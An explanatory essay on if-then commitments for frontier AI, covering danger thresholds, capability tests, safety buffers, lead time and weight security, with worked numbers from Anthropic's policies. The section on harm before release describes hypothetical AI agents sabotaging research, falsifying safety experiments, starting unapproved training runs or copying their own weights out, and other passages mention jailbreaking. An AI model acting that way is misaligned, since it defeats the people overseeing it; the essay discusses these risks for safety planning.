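# Safety buffers and lead time in if-then commitments for frontier AI

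## If-then commitments and their parts

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule about what an AI developer must do once a model can do something dangerous. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies have published policies built around such promises, under names like "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". The policies mostly deal with very large-scale harm, such as the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage described in Anthropic's first version.

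Much of the appeal of if-then commitments comes from their conditional form. People who work on AI disagree sharply about whether dangerous capabilities are close or will never arrive. Someone who thinks they are close can expect the commitment to require serious precautions soon, and someone who thinks they are far off can expect it to require little beyond running some tests, so both can sign it. Karnofsky makes this argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had made it a year earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the founding description of such policies, with the bracketed proviso "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

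### A model that can advise a novice on weapons

Karnofsky's worked example of an if-then commitment concerns chemical and biological weapons. He helped METR develop the idea of such commitments in 2023 and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, so his account is a sympathetic one, but it analyzes the parts of a commitment more carefully than the companies' own documents do.

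The example reflects a worry that a person with the right expertise and a modest budget may be able to make some of these weapons. Few people have the expertise, and very few of those would want to use it that way. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus with a public genome, and adds that others might put the number lower. A model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and diagnosing problems from photographs of the work, would remove much of the protection that comes from so few people having the expertise.

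The *danger level* is the capability at which safeguards become necessary to prevent severe harm. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, Anthropic has called it a capability threshold, and Google DeepMind calls it a critical capability level. In the example, a model reaches the danger level when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person Karnofsky imagines has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but in a follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The exact figures are illustrative, and they show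 how specific a definition has to be before anyone can test for it. Company policies are usually less specific. OpenAI's, for instance, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, ideally when skilled people are trying to get the most out of it. For the weapons example, the perfect test would be to give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that test, so Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Novices could attempt laboratory tasks that are just as hard but use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Or a human expert could play the part of a future model over chat, which would show where novices get stuck and supply material for quicker automated tests. The easiest option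 is to ask the model plain questions about chemistry and biology, which is how most testing was done in 2024.

A low score on an easy-to-run test, such as a set of biology questions, is reassuring because a model that does badly on it is unlikely to coach anyone through making a pathogen. A high score is weak evidence of danger, because answering questions is much easier than coaching. Karnofsky's follow-up proposes a backstop called a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the pathogen. A model that passed might still fall short of the danger level in the real world, but no practical test could show this, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then act as if the danger were real.

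*Safeguards* are the measures that the "then" part requires, and the example requires them in two places. One is at release, when the product must reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. Developers can train the model to refuse, use other AI systems to watch for harmful requests, or try to remove the knowledge from the model. A "red team" then attacks these defenses, and the developer counts them as sufficient only if the team fails. When Karnofsky wrote, users could still get past most models' refusals with the right pattern of dialogue, which is called jailbreaking.

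The other place is storage. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the company's permission. They can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, so even the best misuse filter does not stop someone who has stolen the weights. Karnofsky's condition is that a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. With current technology, the same reasoning counts against publishing such a model's weights, as some developers do with theirs.

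Developers need safeguards for storing a model earlier than safeguards for releasing it. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, but a developer can keep a finished model in-house while it improves the misuse filters. Anthropic (2023) made this distinction in version 1.0 of its policy, promising to have "containment measures" ready before training a model at the next level of risk and "deployment measures" before deploying one. METR made a similar distinction. In its illustration, a developer that cannot prevent misuse keeps the model from all users, including its own staff, while a developer that cannot protect the weights secures them as well as it can and stops developing further models with the same capability.

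The last part is the promise to delay, without which the developer would have no deadline for the safeguards. In Karnofsky's version, the developer should not deploy *or even store* a model past the danger level until the safeguards work. Taken literally, this means stopping before such a model exists, and he accepts that development would probably have to pause once there were warning signs that the danger level was near.

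The follow-up paper lists weapons advice for novices as one of six candidate danger levels. The others concern help for state weapons programs, mass persuasion, state cyber operations, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and the automation of AI research itself. Karnofsky does not think if-then commitments suit every risk. When harm builds up through many small incidents, as with fraud, banks and other institutions can notice and adapt. If a quick, cheap fix exists, a developer can apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible. If-then commitments are for risks whose safeguards take a long time to prepare or still have to be invented, so their timing matters a great deal.

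### Buffer and lead time

The *trigger* is the test result or forecast that sets off the "then" part. It can be set below the danger level. Karnofsky notes that a developer can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the danger level is fairly near, and Google DeepMind promised in its first framework to design "early warning evaluations" for this purpose.

The *safety buffer* is the gap in capability between the trigger and the danger level. The *lead time* is the number of months between the trigger going off and a model reaching the danger level, during which the developer can finish the safeguards. A developer can choose its buffer but can't directly choose its lead time, because that also depends on how fast its models improve.

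Capability has no natural unit, so Anthropic and OpenAI both used *effective compute* in their first policies. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Because methods improve, the same amount of calculation produces a better model each year. Effective compute adjusts for this by measuring how much calculation the same result would have needed without the improvements. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that used as much calculation as last year's would count as 2.5 times the effective compute. Anthropic's original buffer was 6x in effective compute, with a round of tests at every 4x.

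To turn a buffer into a lead time one needs a growth rate. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supplies a convenient one. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 9x. If progress ran at double speed, one year would bring two years' worth, or 9 × 9 = 81x. Now take a developer with a buffer of 9x:

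- at 9x a year, the lead time is 12 months;
- at 81x a year, it is 6 months.

In general, the lead time in years is the logarithm of the buffer divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. A security team that needs nine months to protect the weights has three months to spare in the first case and is three months late in the second, even though the buffer is the same. At the faster pace, the developer would need a buffer of 81x to have a full year of lead time.

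Anthropic offers ninefold growth in effective compute in a year only as an example, but it is plausible. Bengio and Hinton's group also reported that spending on the largest training runs was tripling annually and that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year. Multiplying these figures by the gain from algorithms gives growth of about 10.5x a year. The calculation assumes that growth is smooth and that a given multiple of effective compute always produces the same increase in capability.

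### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19 of that year, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". ARC Evals published its own general account a week later. According to that account, a good policy covers five things: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections those capabilities require, the tests that give early warning, the response if protections are late (including a pause), and some way for outsiders to check.

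METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want anyone to treat them as a substitute for regulation. It also suggested that a developer might continue scaling despite its commitments if it had exhausted other ways of holding back reckless competitors and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

The name came from a paper that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and they asked the major companies to lay out "if-then" commitments to fill the gap until such rules were complete. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the first four examples: Anthropic's, OpenAI's (December 2023), Google DeepMind's (May 2024) and one from the coding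 start-up Magic (July 2024).

Governments gave the practice its biggest push at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The companies also agreed to monitor how close their models were to those thresholds, which is an early form of a safety buffer, though the commitments don't specify its size. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

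### How common the frameworks are, and how binding

Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The report describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks.

Not every framework contains a complete if-then commitment, however. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve published policies part by part. All twelve include safeguards on release, and eleven include security for model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. By METR's lists, six companies had all of these parts: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. A policy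 can thus list many safeguards and still lack capability thresholds or a promise to halt.

A commitment can have all the parts and still be imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve companies, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or judge whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent.

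Most of these commitments are voluntary. Anthropic still describes its policy as a "voluntary framework", and since a rewrite in February 2026 the policy has separated the plans Anthropic will follow on its own from recommendations it will not promise to follow alone. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that includes how they set and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers still largely decide where the danger level lies because, as Alaga and colleagues pointed out in 2024, there is no universal standard for acceptable risk.

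## Why the trigger must come before the dangerous level

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI differs from products that can be tested just before they are sold. Many industries test roughly this way. Carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials before selling anything, because the main risk is to the customer. A badly designed car hurts nobody while it stays at the factory. An AI developer would be following the same approach if it tested each model just before release and added safeguards if the model had reached a defined danger level.

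The plan fails if a model can do harm before its release, if safeguards take a long time to build, if tests are infrequent and their results come late, or if tests miss some of what a model can do. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and they don't all matter for every kind of model.

### Harm before release

METR lists three ways a model could do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, or an employee could misuse it. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it while working as an agent on the company's own systems, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Anthropic called the dangers of "merely possessing" a powerful model "containment risks", and in 2023 it counted both theft and escape among them.

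Theft is the strongest reason for worry, because a thief gets nearly everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These leaks show that weights can get out, although the models were too weak to be dangerous in the sense that matters here.

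The other two harms are more speculative. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes what could go wrong once AI agents do most of a company's research. An agent could falsify a safety experiment, slip bugs into code, or start its own training runs on computers meant for approved experiments. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its scenarios are hypothetical.

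The risk of theft is also harder to end than the other risks. A company can withdraw a public model if it finds a problem, and it can stop employees from using a model if it finds them misusing it. But METR points out that stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights.

Like weights, the techniques and know-how behind AI systems are worth stealing. They are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). An employee can sometimes give them away in a brief conversation, and losing them could in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier for others to reach. A company may have this know-how before it has trained the dangerous model, in which case testing the model can't protect the know-how.

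### How long safeguards take

If safeguards were quick to install, a late warning would matter much less. How long they take depends on whom they have to stop. RAND, which interviewed about 30 experts, sorted the protection of model weights into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers that each would probably defeat. SL2 mostly means following the industry's best practices everywhere, without gaps. The higher levels demand a good deal more:

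| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Central storage of the weights, sign-off by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
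| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, extremely reliable suppliers of hardware and software, eight independent layers |

RAND did not give a timetable for each level, but it warned that some of the measures may take years. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. It generally advised finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, but said that organizations needing several levels within a few years should identify the slowest measures from the higher levels and start on them in parallel. Experts disagreed considerably about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Any estimate of how long it takes to reach SL4 or SL5 therefore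 depends on requirements that experts haven't settled.

A later standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), mainly covers measures that companies have to plan years ahead. It is a first draft, published for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies. Companies' buildings need shielding and controlled entrances modeled on the facilities where governments handle secret intelligence. Their AI chips need built-in protections that take years to develop, and a company can influence a chip only while its maker is still designing it. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

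At the ninefold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, a buffer for those six months has to cover 3x growth. If a company starts from nothing and needs three years, the buffer has to cover 729x. A model that far below the danger level would probably be too weak to show any warning signs in a test. A company therefore can't wait for a capability test before starting work that takes years, and has to start it based on a forecast or on a set date.

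Other estimates are in the same range. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the think tank IFP, Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national effort to make SL5 an option. Nevo was also first author on RAND's 2024 study. Clymer and colleagues write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. These are expert judgments about work that mostly hasn't been done yet.

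Anthropic has already put safeguards in place for a lower level. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, was meant to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model weights or get serious help with weapons. In September 2023 Anthropic said it was "currently preparing" the ASL-3 measures. It activated them in May 2025, about 20 months later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

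Anthropic said that in those months it had put in place more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights and a list of the only programs allowed to run on employees' machines. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit would make copying them slow, giving the company a chance to notice a theft. To prevent misuse, it had built Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material.

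Twenty months is only a rough guide to how long such work takes. Anthropic might have moved faster if a model had already needed ASL-3, but it had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. On the other hand, the twenty months don't cover all the work, since Anthropic had begun some of the security measures before September 2023 and the limits on outgoing data were still "preliminary" when it activated them. It also planned further work against sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop.

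The case does show the value of starting early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company built the safeguards for models it expected soon. If it had waited until a test of Claude Opus 4 showed they were needed, it would have had a finished model in storage and months of security work still to do.

The burden is heavier for small companies. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said that some developers reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person had told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean halting the company's work and assigning the entire team of 30 to security. Painter, who advises companies on these policies, had also seen commitments lead them to hire security and safety staff they otherwise wouldn't have. Painter argued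 that managers stop treating security as optional once they realize it could delay the next model.

Safeguards also have to be defined before they can be built, and defining them takes time. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It now publishes dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap instead.

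One of these goals gives a second measured build time. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set out to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding them. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic finished on October 6, after seven and a half months. It tested its automated system on eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty hunters took weeks or months.

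Anthropic delayed a harder security project, which was to prototype how its main work would run under extreme security. It had promised a list of the necessary components and a first cost analysis by May 15, 2026, but moved the date to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. By then it had built prototypes but done little on physical security. Anthropic's own view of the timing also changed within five months. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

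AI may speed up some of this work, as it did the search for jailbreaks. It's less clear that AI can speed up constructing a building or designing a chip by much, and those are the parts that take years.

The current goals also leave a possible gap. Anthropic (2026) thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its broad security upgrade is targeted for July 1, 2027, and is not among the goals it names as likely to be done in time. The SL5 Task Force chose its own target of 2028 or 2029 with a company approaching that stage of automation in mind. If the earliest forecast is right, the strongest protection will arrive at least a year late.

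### Tests that come late

Anthropic explained in 2023 why it could not simply watch a model approach the dangerous level and stop in time. Developers train models in discrete sizes, so capability can rise a lot from one model to the next. Testing a model partway through training takes extra work. A serious test also takes time, because testers usually have to fine-tune the model first, training it a little further so that it does its best on the task.

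The most informative tests, such as the laboratory studies with novices that Karnofsky described, tend to be the slowest. Painter said in early 2025 that researchers were already turning to such studies because quick automated tests could no longer show that a model was incapable. If that continues, developers will wait longer for useful results just as models approach the dangerous level.

Internal use can also begin before the results are in. In a roadmap goal that it retired in October 2026, Anthropic said that the executive in charge of the policy "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before the company finishes auditing whether the model behaves as intended.

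Even a finished test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Anthropic conceded in its first policy that nobody could determine the true upper limit of what a model can do. A model may therefore pass the dangerous level some time before any test detects it.

### What a trigger at the danger level would cost

These delays add up. Suppose a model reaches the danger level on January 1, partway through training. The next round of tests starts six weeks later and takes another six weeks, so the developer learns of the problem in late March. It stops training at once and begins to build the safeguards, which take nine months. By the time the safeguards are ready, the weights have been dangerous and poorly protected for almost a year. If the first round of tests misses the capability and a second round three months later finds it, the period is about 15 months.

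To avoid any unprotected period, the developer needs a lead time at least as long as

*wait for the next tests + time to run them + delay from a missed capability + time to build the safeguards.*

Even with instant, perfect tests, the developer in the example would be nine months late. If it had instead built the safeguards in advance and only had to switch them on, it would be about three months late. If nobody could steal or misuse the model before release, the developer could store it for the whole year and lose only money. The need for lead time therefore depends mainly on whether merely possessing the model is dangerous, which varies from one kind of model to another.

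### When a test before release is enough

If customers can reach a model only through the company's servers, a test just before release is early enough to prevent them from misusing it. The company can hold the model back until its filters work, as Anthropic did when it delayed the release of its Mythos-class models, and it can cut off access later if it discovers a problem. METR calls such tests probably necessary and says they can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons.

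The same test comes too late to prevent theft, because by then the weights may have been on the company's computers for months. The trigger for securing the weights therefore has to go off before the model reaches the dangerous level, while the trigger for misuse filters can wait until release. It would still be wise to start on the filters early, because a finished model that can't be sold is expensive, and Painter expects developers to feel pressure to break their own limits if a model has the capability before the safeguards are ready.

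A model that only the company itself uses may never go through a pre-release test. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI automates research, companies will get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track models used inside companies. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models.

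At a minimum, METR calls for testing these models before widespread internal use. This can protect against misuse by employees and against agents with unwanted goals, because the company can still decide who may use the model and for what. The company has to finish the test before it opens up access. Theft is a separate problem that it must deal with before the model exists.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so the developer's last chance to act on a test result is before publication. At that point, the developer has to judge what anyone in the world might do with the model in the coming years. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that someone with the weights could almost certainly remove a model's refusal training for less than 1 percent of what the original training cost. Better tools and methods will also keep making a published model more useful, for both good and bad purposes.

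The developer needs to stop publication well below the danger level because other people could make the model more capable after it is published. This buffer is not meant to give the developer time to finish safeguards, since the developer has none that would survive publication.

The pre-release test is least useful when a model becomes dangerous during training. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a thief can use one of those just as easily as the final version. An early copy may be easier to misuse, because developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Partly for this reason, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to any model that was dangerous at any stage of training.

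Tests during training help, but they are harder to interpret because the model hasn't yet had the later training that would bring out its abilities, and its performance may not rise steadily with compute. The developer has to either set the trigger low enough to allow for both problems or act on a forecast made before training begins. Anthropic promised in 2023 to make such forecasts before every training run, though only to inform its executives and board. METR would give such forecasts more weight, because it wants developers to avoid training models that their safeguards could not handle.

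### The cost of acting early

A trigger set below the dangerous level will sometimes go off for a danger that never arrives, and the resulting safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic's classifiers use extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate requests. RAND warns that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that require the largest sacrifices of this kind.

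The usual reply to skeptics, which Painter also gives, is that a commitment will require little of anyone if the skeptics are right. This is persuasive for a trigger at the danger level, but a buffer weakens it. The wider the buffer, the more often skeptics will have to take precautions against something they think will never happen.

A better reply is that companies can act early without doing everything early. The SL5 Task Force wants them to build the slow parts in advance and leave the most burdensome restrictions switched off until they are needed. Companies can also reverse many precautions. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without having established that Claude Opus 4 required it, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them. Its 2023 policy also let it replace a test that proved too cautious. A purpose-built data center is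 much harder to undo, so the objection is stronger against construction than against software.

Whether preparing early is worth the cost depends on the odds. Suppose a dangerous model left poorly protected for a year has a 1 percent chance of being stolen and causing $100 billion in damage. Being ready a year earlier would then be worth up to $1 billion. If the dangerous model has only a one-in-four chance of arriving at all, the figure falls to $250 million. These probabilities are invented, and the value of preparing early changes in proportion to them, but even a fairly unlikely danger can justify a lot of preparation if the harm is large enough.

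The calculation is for society as a whole, but the company pays for the precautions and other people would suffer most of the damage. This gives the company a reason to prepare less than it should. It may also fall behind competitors that take fewer precautions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now argues some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

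### Whether any buffer is cautious enough

Other critics think early triggers don't go far enough. If nobody can establish the limits of a model's abilities, any model might already be past the danger level, and a buffer gives a false sense of safety. Painter illustrated the difficulty with AI research tasks that METR had spent months designing and that took human experts eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter expected that models might soon master these tasks, leaving the tests unable to show what a model can't do.

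But a developer only needs to allow for abilities that a plausible attacker could add to the model, not every conceivable one. Anthropic's 2023 definition was a reasonable attempt at this. It counted a model as dangerous if the best known techniques could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of the total training cost. For a model that cost $78 million to train, testers would have to consider up to $780,000 of further work, which is demanding but finite.

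Developers can also make doubt about a model's abilities a trigger. By May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards both when a model reached a threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under such a rule, weaker tests lead to earlier safeguards, as they should. The rule works well when the safeguards are ready to switch on, as they were for ASL-3. SL5 safeguards don't yet exist, so a developer in doubt would have to stop, which makes the critics' objection much harder to answer. Painter thought that faster progress on security would relieve the pressure on developers in that position, and that they should learn to control models whose dangerous abilities they can no longer rule out.

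Clymer and colleagues suggest relying less on a single test. They propose that companies track how much of their code AI agents write and how long a task the agents can handle, and tighten security and oversight step by step as those numbers rise.

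## Evaluation intervals and the first numerical buffer

An early trigger is useful only if someone checks for it often enough. A developer therefore has to choose both a buffer and an evaluation interval, which is how much a model may improve between checks. Anthropic's September 2023 policy set the interval at 4x and the buffer at 6x. The policy required the 4x check even partway through a training run, and Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months.

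The 4x rule dealt with progress from larger training runs and better training methods. The three-month rule dealt with improvements to existing models, which engineers can make more capable by fine-tuning them further or giving them better tools. To save effort, Anthropic allowed a quick multiple-choice test to come first, so that only models that did well on it would need slower and more thorough testing.

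Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue while tests ran. If both had been 4x, a model could have reached the danger level just as a round of tests began, and the company would have had to stop training for every round to be safe. Anthropic added that more dangerous models might need tests at every 2x, or a more cautious buffer.

### How much of the buffer is left

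Suppose the trigger is at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger level is at 6. A model checked at 0.99 doesn't set off the trigger. By the next check, its effective compute has grown 4x to 3.96, which leaves a buffer of 6 ÷ 3.96, or about 1.5x, before the danger level.

That is the worst case. If the first check had found the model at 1.01, the developer would have had nearly the whole 6x left. If the trigger is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks on a logarithmic scale, half of all overshoots will be smaller than 2x, leaving at least 3x.

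The formula given earlier converts these multiples into time. The table uses the same two growth rates, 9x a year for ordinary progress and 81x a year for progress at double speed.

| Distance in effective compute | Time at 9x a year | Time at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6x, the whole buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4x, one evaluation interval | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 3x, left in the middle case | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |
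| 1.5x, left in the worst case | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

In the worst case, the testers have 2.2 months at the ordinary rate to run the tests and reach a decision, which is enough time for six weeks of testing. At double that rate they have 1.1 months, and a model could pass the danger level before the six weeks were over.

Neither figure leaves enough time to build safeguards. Anthropic needed about 20 months to get from its first policy to activating ASL-3, and even the full 6x buffer provides less than ten months. The 2023 policy dealt with this by requiring a pause in training if the safeguards weren't ready. The buffer only had to be large enough for training to stop before the model reached the danger level, and the pause would provide the rest of the time needed to finish the safeguards.

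The three-month rule would have improved the worst case, provided it applied to the newest model. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows 1.7x in three months, so quarterly checks would leave about 3.5x of the buffer, or nearly seven months. If it grows 81x a year, it grows 3x in a quarter, which leaves 2x, or just under two months. But Anthropic described the quarterly tests as a way to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and it's not clear that they would have covered a model still in training.

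### Growth during a single training run

Converting compute into time with a yearly growth rate can also be misleading, because developers train models in discrete sizes and most of a year's growth can happen during one training run.

Suppose a company's last model was just under the trigger, at about 1 unit. The company trains a successor to 8 units over four months on a fixed number of chips, so the new model gains 2 units a month. It matches the old model after two weeks, reaches the 4x check after two months, and reaches the danger level after three. The testers have one month between the check and the danger level rather than 2.2, even though a company that trained one such model a year would grow slightly more slowly than 9x a year.

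The example is simplified. A half-trained model usually does somewhat worse than a finished one that used the same compute, so the real margin might be a little longer. The company could also solve the problem completely by stopping training at the 4x point and waiting for the results. But its chips would then sit idle or need other work, and avoiding this was one reason for making the buffer larger than the interval.

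A yearly average is still a fair guide to when a company will need its next set of safeguards, but the speed of the training run matters more for deciding how quickly testers have to work.

### What the numbers assume

The scheme requires a way to measure effective compute. Anthropic planned to track how capability rises with scale, for example through a model's loss on a test set, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A developer can train a series of increasingly large models by one fixed method and plot their loss against the compute used to train them. Suppose a new model, trained by better methods, has a loss that the old method would reach only with four times the compute of the last tested model. Its effective compute has grown 4x, even if training it took much less than four times the actual compute.

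The 4x interval limits the growth of a dangerous skill only if that skill rises along with effective compute. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and advice on growing a pathogen is a tiny part of what a model learns. A company that added specialized biology data to its training might greatly improve the model's dangerous skill while barely changing its average loss.

By May 2025 Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets closer to the skills it worried about, such as coding and science. It called the choice of method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another metric. It had no way to express gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools as a multiple of compute, so it still counted them in calendar time.

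The 6x buffer needs a stronger assumption than the 4x interval. A developer can at least try to measure how far a model has come since the last check. But to place a trigger 6x below the danger level, testers would have to know how a model with one-sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute performs on their tests. They can't work this out from measurements, because no model has reached the danger level.

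Testers can make an estimate by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, if those scores rise smoothly. They can also remove the hardest steps from a dangerous task and use the easier version as the trigger, but then they have to guess how much extra compute a model would need to manage the missing steps. A developer could test either method on a harmless skill its models have already mastered, by checking how an earlier model with one-sixth of the compute scored. This would show how much such estimates vary, though the dangerous skill might behave differently.

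### Anthropic's first-year review

In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic published a review of its compliance. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It had also replaced the policy's listed autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some tests did not use basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, which the review did not name, the tests had not been explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

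The three-day delay was the least important of them. Effective compute growing 9x a year rises by less than 2 percent in three days, and Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve the tests.

The missing buffer mattered more, because nobody can say whether a 4x interval is short enough without knowing whether the trigger lies 6x or 2x below the danger level. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while capabilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

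Weak testing also uses up the buffer, because it makes a model look further from the danger level than it is. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, a member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team conceded that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but said the models were far enough from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the result. That defense is reasonable when the distance is large, but it will be less useful for models near a threshold, where a numerical buffer would matter most.

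### The 2024 revision

In the policy it published with the review, Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer, kept the 4x interval, and doubled the calendar interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in its current policy, testing every three months had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough for anyone to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

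The old schedule also had a practical flaw. A commenter on the LessWrong critique read it as running from the end of one round of tests to the end of the next, so a team had to know in advance how long its tests would take. The new rules required a full round when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model, meaning a 4x gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Testers should then ideally finish within about a month.

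At 9x a year, effective compute grows about 1.2x in a month. By the time Anthropic reached a decision, a model could therefore have 4.8x the effective compute it had at its last full assessment. At 81x a year, it could have about 5.8x. The old 6x buffer would have covered both, though the second only barely, but the new policy had no equivalent figure.

When Anthropic argued that a model was far enough below each threshold, it had to leave some room for later improvements, including those that a thief might make to a stolen model. It also had to forecast informally how the results might change before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge could limit further training to less than 4x until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Checking more often near the danger level makes sense because an overshoot is most likely to matter there, but the policy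 left this to the executive's discretion.

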